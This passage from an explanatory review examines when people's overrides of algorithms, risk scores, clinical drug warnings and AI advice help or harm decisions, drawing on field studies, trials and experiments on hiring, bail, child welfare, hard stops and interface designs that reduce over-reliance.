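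Hoffman and colleagues had no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error was less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but the researchers found no sign of this in the output data, which covered about a quarter of the workers. The study didn't randomly vary how much discretion managers had, so those who made the most exceptions may have differed in other ways that affected how long their workers stayed.

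Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, report that merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products in their growth stage. One likely reason is that newer products have short sales histories, so the tool has little data to learn from and a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

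### Where discretion helped

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result overall. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that profitability was 4.92% higher on average when merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm than when the company relied on automation alone. Newer products probably don't explain much of this gain, because the experiment's web appendix classes only 521 of its 17,476 products as growing. A better explanation may be that merchants corrected the forecast and then let the algorithm calculate how much to stock. But this is a guess, because neither experiment compared changing a forecast with overriding the final decision.

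Ordinary sales forecasts are easier to study because a company usually learns what it sold and can compare that with both the original and the adjusted forecast. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. Forecasters may be too optimistic about sales, or may need stronger evidence before they lower a forecast. The clothing buyer who raises an order from 400 coats to 450 is making the riskier kind of change, although a rival's closure is a better reason for it than general optimism.

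The best evidence that staff can correct a faulty system comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scored most reports from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter care or be reported again. When the risk of entering care scored 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

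A software fault caused the tool to treat some facts in a family's records as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The extra investigations therefore seem to have been justified.

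Workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. Many had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both advantages helped, and question whether people who have only worked with the tool would do as well.

Workers seem to have been better at correcting scores that were too low than at overriding mistaken flags for investigation. A flagged report needed a supervisor's approval to close. Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, which suggests some ability to spot a wrong flag. But Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. Workers investigated the flagged ones more often, and those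 investigations led to services less often. These differences hint at automation bias, but only 41 reports were wrongly flagged and neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

The fault did not affect families at random, so those with scores that were too low may have been at greater risk than even their corrected scores suggested. Workers may then have investigated because a call sounded alarming, without realising that the score was wrong. Their decisions would still have been good, but the study would overstate how well people can detect a faulty score.

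*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of two models' scores people saw. Admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 based on the predicted chance of admission. The two models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Seeing the higher of the two scores made little difference to whether officers admitted someone.

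Officers' judgement therefore seems to have protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models. But the result would have been the same if officers had ignored the scores, in which case the tool wouldn't have helped either. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers made good ones.

Overrides can also change how a system affects different groups. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the hotline tool alone had selected the same number of reports for investigation, it would have chosen 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the rest. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, the same nine-point gap as before the tool was introduced. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' overrides widened racial gaps in detention. Lee and colleagues cite research that found judges there more often replaced the recommended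 default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Information, skill and incentives

Private information, facts that the person has and the system does not use, helps explain why the hotline workers did well. It isn't enough by itself, because the bail judges and hiring managers had some too. The judges' reports described the charges and the defendant's housing, and sometimes mentioned signs of mental illness. The managers had interviews and CVs.

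Angelova and colleagues found that judges who did better than the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used the available information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been accused of a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

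These findings make it hard to decide who should have the right to override. Frequent overrides were a warning sign among hiring managers, but among court judges the number of overrides did not separate the good from the bad. A court would have to look at each judge's results instead, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of child-welfare caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. Disregarding middling scores could be sensible, since they give little reason to choose either option, but it could also mean that workers miss useful differences between those cases.

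Incentives matter too, because people may override advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they didn't have to work with poor hires and had less chance to learn from them. Judges may worry about blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on official advice may face less criticism if that person is later arrested.

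More public scrutiny doesn't necessarily make overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so relying more on the algorithm did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

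### A limited number of overrides

Instead of banning overrides, an organisation could limit how many each person may make. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, analyse how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides across a series of decisions otherwise made by a standard rule. Overriding the rule now may help one household, but it leaves one fewer override for later.

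Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit the caseworker can expect with *t* decisions still to come and *k* overrides left. If *t* decisions will remain after the current one, the caseworker should override only if the immediate gain is at least

*V*(*t*, *k*) − *V*(*t*, *k* − 1),

which is the value of saving the override.

As a simplified example, suppose a caseworker can override once in two days. In one office, overriding gains 4 or 6 each day, with equal probability. In another, it gains 1 on 90% of days and 41 on the other 10%. The average gain is 5 in both offices, so the caseworker should use the override on the first day only if it would gain more than 5. That happens half the time in the first office but only a tenth of the time in the second, so the caseworker should wait more often when a few cases matter far more than the rest.

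Pokharel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best rate of overriding depends on this pattern of gains, not on their size. Doubling every gain in the example also doubles the value of waiting, so the caseworker should still override on the same days.

The researchers compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelters or to scarcer transitional housing. When places in one type of housing had recently become free, caseworkers were more likely to depart from the usual pattern and assign households to it. They also did so more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. These patterns support the model only loosely, because staffing and intake schedules could produce the same timing. The researchers also had to infer the standard rule from past assignments, so some of these "overrides"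 may have been routine decisions.

The model assumes that caseworkers can tell how much each override would gain. Most of the bail judges apparently could not. An override budget would limit the harm from such judges' overrides, but it would not help them choose which cases to override, and it would restrict the few who do better than the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work showing that a firm can sometimes do best by capping the number of exceptions its managers make. The earlier experiments in which people could change any 10 of 20 forecasts used such a budget. It made people more willing to use the forecasting model but did not always make them more accurate.

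### Trading accuracy for uptake

The field studies mostly ask whether people do better or worse than a system they already have. An organisation whose staff can refuse a system also has to consider how many will use it. If *u* is uptake, meaning the share of people who use the system, the average error is

*u* × (error with the system) + (1 − *u*) × (error without it).

The table applies this to the experiments on predicting students' test results. The model's error of 17.5 percentiles and the uptake rates of 32% and 76% come from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. The other two error figures are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the trade-off.

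| Arrangement | Uptake | Error among users | Error among non-users | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the forecasts | 32% | 17.5 | 23 (assumed) | 21.2 |
| Users can adjust the forecasts | 76% | 18.5 (assumed) | 23 (assumed) | 19.6 |
| Everyone follows the forecasts unchanged | 100% | 17.5 | None | 17.5 |

In this example, adjustments make the forecasts one percentile less accurate, but the average error still falls by about 1.7 percentiles because far more people use the model. Allowing adjustments would remain worthwhile until the error among the model's users reached about 20.7 percentiles, where the harm from their changes would cancel the benefit of higher uptake.

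In general, allowing adjustments pays if

*u*₁(*n* − *a*) > *u*₀(*n* − *s*),

where *u*₁ and *u*₀ are uptake with and without adjustment, *n* is the error without the system, *a* the error with an adjusted forecast, and *s* the error with an unchanged one. Each side is the share of people who use the system multiplied by how much it helps them.

Whether allowing adjustment improves decisions therefore depends heavily on how many people would use a fixed system. If 70% would use it and allowing adjustment raised that to 76%, the adjusted error would have to stay below about 17.9 to reduce the average error. The assumed adjusted error of 18.5 would increase the average. Sele and Chugunova's experiment was closer to this case, since most people already chose the algorithm when they could not adjust it, and adjustment made the predictions slightly less accurate.

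The calculation also assumes that people who decline the system forecast equally well under both arrangements. That was not true in the airline experiment, where people who declined a partly adjustable model forecast worse. An organisation would need to measure error among both users and non-users before relying on this kind of estimate.

A mandate would achieve the lowest error in the table only if everyone followed the forecasts. For it to do better than voluntary use with adjustments, more than about 62% of decisions would have to follow the unchanged forecast, if the rest have the assumed unaided error of 23. Kentucky's judges followed their default in only about a third of cases, and employees can meet a usage quota without relying on the system.

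## What happens when clinicians cannot dismiss a computer warning?

When clinicians cannot dismiss a drug warning, they change more prescriptions, but some patients wait longer for treatment they need. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that an ethics board stopped early because of these delays. Whether patients end up healthier is much less certain, because few studies of drug warnings measure that.

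### From a notice to a block

Physicians in many hospitals and clinics order drugs on a computer. The software checks each order against the patient's record and a database of known risks, such as excessive doses, allergies and drugs that interact badly. If it finds a match, it displays a warning. Designers can make the warning easy or hard to override.

| Type of warning | What the clinician must do to go ahead |
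|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing, because the text appears without interrupting the order |
| Dismissible warning, no reason required | Close it |
| Dismissible warning, reason required | Choose or type a reason |
| Hard stop | Get someone else to lift the block, if anyone can |

This strict meaning of "hard stop" comes from a 2018 review by Powers and colleagues at Yale University, which TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes at length. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies it to any warning that a prescriber must answer before moving on, so a warning that a physician could clear by typing "will monitor" would count as a hard stop.

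### How often clinicians override drug warnings

Clinicians override most drug warnings they can dismiss. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates of 49–96%. Serious overdose warnings were the clearest exception, with clinicians at one hospital overriding only 27% of them.

Recent figures are similar. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The older review also covered allergy and dose warnings, so the two figures cannot show whether clinicians' behaviour has changed.

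Clinicians have little time for each warning. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where warnings interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of their time. That is an average of less than five seconds per warning, enough to recognise a familiar message but not to check a patient's record.

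### Justified and unjustified overrides

A warning can be factually correct and still give the wrong advice. Two drugs may interact, but the patient may have taken both safely before or have no good alternative, or the physician may plan to monitor for side effects. Van der Sijs and colleagues call an override justified in such cases, or when the warning relies on an outdated record. An override is unjustified if the clinician ignored or misunderstood a warning that should have changed the order. Obeying a warning can also be a mistake if it means cancelling a drug the patient needs.

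In one American primary-care study in the 2006 review, independent reviewers agreed with 95.6% of physicians' overrides of valid warnings. But O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. This range probably reflects differences in both the warnings and the reviewers' standards.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows how much overrides can depend on the patient's history. The warnings appeared when a clinician ordered certain painkillers for someone whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but the paper's counts imply that they overrode only about 4% of the rest (37 of 949). So clinicians were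 not dismissing these warnings automatically. Many may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again, although past tolerance does not prove that the drug was safe.

Most overrides do no visible harm. In three studies in the 2006 review, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Events judged preventable by heeding the warning followed 0.8% of overrides in one of the two studies that assessed this, and none in the other.

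### Alert fatigue

Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, recalls managing the introduction of an ordering system at a university hospital in Rotterdam. Physicians complained that it produced too many useless warnings and admitted that they often overrode warnings without reading them. Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians are so worn down by the number of warnings that they ignore important ones along with trivial ones.

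False alarms contribute to alert fatigue, but so can correct warnings that repeat what the clinician already knows or come at a bad time. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation plan. The prompt appeared when the clinician had opened the record for another reason and updating the plan was not a priority.

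Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, but they seldom define how to measure fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working measure, the number of alerts. They argue that fatigue is a likely explanation when clinicians override every kind of warning at a similarly high rate. If clinicians wrongly override one kind much more than others, they may be misjudging that risk. Showing fewer warnings could help in the first case, but explaining the danger more clearly might be better in the second.

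Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Few studies have the data for this, and trends in simple override rates vary. At one hospital in the 2006 review, the override rate for allergy warnings rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Clinicians accepted 60–66% of the gene-based painkiller warnings each year from 2020 to 2024, with no steady decline.

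### A trial that blocked a dangerous combination

Warnings that clinicians can dismiss seem to do little for patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The warnings modestly changed what clinicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce harm from drug interactions or deaths. The confidence intervals are wide, so a benefit is still possible. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 69 studies of many kinds of warning, is more favourable. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most that measured patients' outcomes reported a benefit.

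If warnings fail because clinicians override them, blocking the order could solve the problem. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of this approach that Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began at two hospitals in August 2006. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

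The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered the combination, which was the hospital's existing policy. In the other group, a pop-up window blocked the order and showed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering warfarin saw an instruction to stop the antibiotic first.

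Clinicians could bypass the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. The researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could give this reason without anyone else's approval. Clinicians gave this reason for only seven alerts.

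The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered an alert. Clinicians who received the alert therefore reordered about half as often as the control group, in 43% of cases compared with 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar write that the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds of reordering, after adjustment.

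The ten-minute limit favors a pop-up over a phone call, because the trial would not have counted an order that a pharmacist persuaded a clinician in the control group to change half an hour later. The difference in what patients finally received may therefore have been smaller than these figures suggest. The alert worked best in its first three months and became steadily less effective after that, though the two groups still differed at the end.

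Four patients in the alert group did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

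Four of the 52 patients the alerts concerned had a treatment delayed or missed, which is a high proportion (about one in 13). But the trial cannot show whether the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers did not count the bleeds it prevented. They also looked specifically for delays caused by the alert, so the trial is a poor guide to how often a pharmacist's phone call would have delayed treatment.

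### Hard stops and workarounds

The 2018 review by Powers and colleagues covered 32 articles on hard stops. Most of the studies reported improvements, including fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Hard stops did better than dismissible warnings in three of the four studies that compared them directly. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, the two worked about equally well.

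No study in the review compared how often patients were harmed under the two kinds of warning, so harm like that in Philadelphia could be common or rare. Hospitals may also be more likely to publish successful projects than failed ones.

Some clinicians worked around the blocks. Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found poor acceptance. One hospital required clinicians to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a standard form, but they avoided the form, and the purpose appeared in records no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered a block. In a third, clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

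These workarounds resemble the padded queries employees submit to meet a usage quota, but false data in a medical record can mislead the next clinician who treats the patient. The studies that found better acceptance attributed it to involving users and acting quickly on their complaints. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) also recommends that hospitals involve physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops.

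### Offering another treatment instead of a refusal

In 2003, David Bates and colleagues drew on their own experience to publish ten "commandments" for clinical decision support, which are listed in Cardiovascular Business' *Clinical Decision Support*. Two concern refusals: physicians "will strongly resist stopping", and "changing direction is easier than stopping". A warning should therefore suggest another drug or dose, not just tell the physician to stop.

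The alternative here is another treatment, not an alternative to the system, because the physician still has to order it through the same software.

The advice is plausible, because a patient with an infection still needs treatment after the physician cancels an antibiotic. The Philadelphia pop-up did not suggest another antibiotic, so clinicians had to work out the next step. Suggesting one might have prevented some of the delays, but it would not have helped the two patients who needed warfarin.

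Van der Sijs and colleagues noted in 2006 that the advocates of including suggested alternatives in warnings all came from one centre. Sceptics feared that physicians would accept the suggestions without thinking, and one study had found that physicians did not act on controversial suggestions.

Later trials give the advice some support. CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* reports two randomised trials of prompts that appeared when physicians ordered antibiotics. The prompts used each patient's risk factors and safely reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics, which act against a wider range of bacteria, in patients unlikely to have a resistant infection. These patients still needed an antibiotic, so the prompts in effect directed physicians to a different one. But the trials did not compare these prompts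 with ones that only told physicians to stop.

Medical Economics' *‘Choice overload’ may not apply to physicians, new study suggests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 402 American primary-care physicians responded to common clinical scenarios. Offering two or more evidence-based alternatives made them more likely to change the treatment. Part of this effect could arise because a longer list gives physicians more ways to move away from their first choice. The experiment also involved no real patients.

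Physicians may reject a warning even when it suggests a treatment. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a warning that recommended medication for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Physicians overrode it 59.6% of the time. They most often said that they would measure blood pressure again, review the record or discuss the matter with the patient. These can be sound reasons to wait, but the override alone does not show whether the physician followed through.

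Physicians can also respond well to a request to stop. In January 2026, Lauffenburger and colleagues published a randomised trial of two electronic tools that encouraged physicians to stop or gradually reduce risky drugs for older adults. Consultant360 quotes their conclusion that such tools significantly increased how often physicians stopped or reduced these drugs. The trial took place at one academic centre, and gradually reducing a dose is itself a way to change direction. Still, the result suggests that Bates and colleagues' rule describes a tendency that warnings can sometimes overcome.

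### When is blocking defensible?

Compared with a dismissible warning, a hard stop mainly affects the orders that clinicians would have placed anyway. It prevents unjustified overrides and obstructs justified ones. Blocking does more good than harm when the earlier condition for a useful override is reversed:

(1 − *q*)*L* > *qG*,

where *q* is the share of overrides that are justified, *L* the harm from an unjustified one and *G* the harm from obstructing a justified one. In the primary-care study where reviewers agreed with 95.6% of overrides, blocking would have been worthwhile only if an unjustified override did about 22 times as much harm as obstructing a justified one.

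Whether a block is justified therefore depends on the harm of delaying the drug as well as the harm the drug could do. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of isotretinoin, a severe acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A patient wrongly recorded as pregnant loses little by waiting a day for it.

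Blocking is harder to defend when the warning is often wrong and waiting is dangerous. The 2006 review describes a hospital system where nobody could override a penicillin allergy warning, even though recorded allergies are often incomplete or only partly correct. A patient with a serious infection could go without the best treatment because of an old mistake in the record.

Making warnings more precise may also remove the need to block orders. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of warnings about newer drugs that prevent blood clots. The researchers included only warnings that reflected a clear consensus about correct prescribing, and they tested the design with users. Clinicians changed their order after 34.2% of the warnings without being forced to. A hospital would then need to block the remaining two-thirds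 of orders only if many of them were dangerous.

An emergency route for releasing blocked orders reduces the harm of delaying justified ones. Suppose nine out of ten overrides are justified, each unjustified override does 50 units of harm, and each delay to a justified order does 10. Blocking ten such orders prevents 50 units of harm and causes 90. If clinicians can release an order with a quick call to a pharmacist, and this cuts the harm of each delay to 1, blocking causes only 9 units of harm and still prevents 50, as long as the pharmacist doesn't also approve the unjustified order.

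However, the route has to work in practice. The Philadelphia clinicians could phone the pharmacy, but four patients still had treatment delayed or missed. The critically ill patient apparently needed the antibiotic for a preventive use that the pop-up allowed without a call. Someone with authority to lift the block should be available day and night, and the warning should clearly show how to reach them. A hospital should also follow up each blocked order, because if the clinician gives up, there is no override to review.

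## Which ways of presenting advice improve the use of overrides?

Designs that make people think before they accept advice have the best record of helping them catch its errors, although they don't always work. Showing people more of a system's reasoning often just makes them follow its advice more. Requiring a reason for each override can prevent careless ones but also discourage justified ones.

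### More agreement or better judgement?

A design can raise accuracy without helping users tell right advice from wrong. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the user made ten detrimental and eight corrective overrides and got 78 decisions right. If an extra confirmation step halved both kinds of override, the user would make five detrimental and four corrective ones and get 79 right. The gain would come entirely from overriding less, and with a less accurate system the same step would lower accuracy.

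Researchers need to measure both how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. A design clearly improves judgement if it raises one rate without lowering the other. If one rate rises and the other falls by a similar amount, people are only agreeing more, or less, with everything the system recommends.

### Advice broken down by type of evidence

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use advice better when they can see what each type of evidence suggests. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and an AI model's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, and some saw short written explanations.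 Three car experts had set the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
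| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The share of right decisions rose by about five percentage points between the first and last rows, although people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. In every 100 decisions, the AI was right 75 times and wrong 25 times. People who saw everything followed right advice about seven more times and overrode wrong advice about two fewer times. The gain was much larger than the loss because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If the AI had been right only half the time, and people had followed and overridden its advice at the same rates, the share of right decisions would have risen by less than one point. If it had been right less than about 47% of the time, the share would have fallen.

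People who saw everything were barely better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw only the overall verdict. Those who saw only the verdict followed it 67.8% of the time when it was right and 56.2% when it was wrong, a gap of 11.6 points. The gap was 12.8 points for those who saw everything. Every group also scored below the 75% accuracy it would have reached by always following the AI.

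When the separate verdicts agreed, seeing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also cut the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications conflicted, seeing them had almost no effect.

Agreement among the separate verdicts was no reason to trust the overall verdict more here, because the researchers had made the overall verdict equally accurate whether or not the separate ones agreed. The separate verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. But participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative. Paying attention to agreement would be sensible in a system where it does predict accuracy.

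Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users how reliable the system is when they do. This would avoid the false reassurance. It would help people catch errors only if conflict predicts errors and people respond to the warning. They did not respond when the conflict was shown without a comment on reliability.

### Explanations that people can check

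Written explanations did slightly better than separate verdicts in the car experiment. With explanations, people followed right advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%), and corrective overrides did not detectably fall. But the researchers could not show that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. The researchers suggest that the explanations described the AI's reasoning without giving people new evidence about the car.

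*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people weigh whether an explanation is worth their effort. In experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). An explanation that points to one line in a contract might therefore help more than one that requires the user to reread the whole contract.

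Explanations can also make people override more often without making their overrides more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" instead of words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

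### Systems that sometimes decline to advise

A system can also reduce the need for overrides by abstaining, or giving no advice, when it is likely to be wrong. Abstention may affect how people treat the advice they still receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each time, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

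The researchers told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. On two randomly chosen tasks of the middle four, this group saw "No advice available." The other group received advice every time. On the last two tasks, both groups received a recommendation to switch to a good option they had not chosen. The researchers measured how often people accepted these recommendations. They treated the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest as experts.

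| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted later advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Experts' mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others' mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The rise among self-rated experts was clearly different from the small fall among everyone else, which could be due to chance. Withholding advice seems to have kept the experts from losing interest. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance in the two groups was similar before the AI first declined to advise (61% and 57%). Afterwards, acceptance was 67% in the group where the AI sometimes declined and 41% in the group it always advised.

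Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement, which would resemble clinicians' alert fatigue. But they estimate that the lower burden raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, far less than the 15-point difference. The group that always got advice was also sometimes advised to replace one good option with another, which may have irritated the experts. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but there were few experts.

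The experiment cannot show whether abstention improves overrides, because the AI's advice was always right. Experts who saw less advice were more often right in the end, but a design that makes experts more receptive might also make them accept more wrong advice. The researchers withheld advice at random to isolate people's reactions, whereas a real system would withhold it when its confidence was low. Choosing those cases well could leave users with less wrong advice to override, but it would also leave them without help on what may be the hardest decisions.

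### Making people think first

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists frictionless interfaces among the possible causes of over-reliance. "Cognitive forcing" adds friction by interrupting people so that they think about a case before they accept advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that delayed an AI's advice. They analysed the answers of 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds.

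| Questions | Right ingredient removed: suggestion shown immediately | Right ingredient removed: forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| AI was right | About 72% | About 67% |

(The figures in the last row are rough estimates calculated from the other two rows.)

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected. People followed wrong suggestions 16 percentage points less often and right ones only about five points less often, which looks like better judgement. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was usually right. Wrong suggestions still did harm, since people without any AI did better on the questions that the AI got wrong, removing the right ingredient in 49% of them. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably from one another.

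Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites research on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

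The questions people answer before reviewing advice can also affect how much they rely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Some participants answered questions about the AI's plan for the task before reviewing its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking how the result would change if a step were different worked less well, and asking both kinds of question gave no added benefit. However, reduced over-reliance alone does not show whether people also became more likely to reject good drafts.

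People who answer before seeing advice can compare it with their own judgement, but they may then hold on to a wrong answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's. The odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after adjustment for whether each answer was right. A reduction of that size would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. The analysis cannot show that committing to an answer made people stubborn, because confident people might have resisted the advice anyway.

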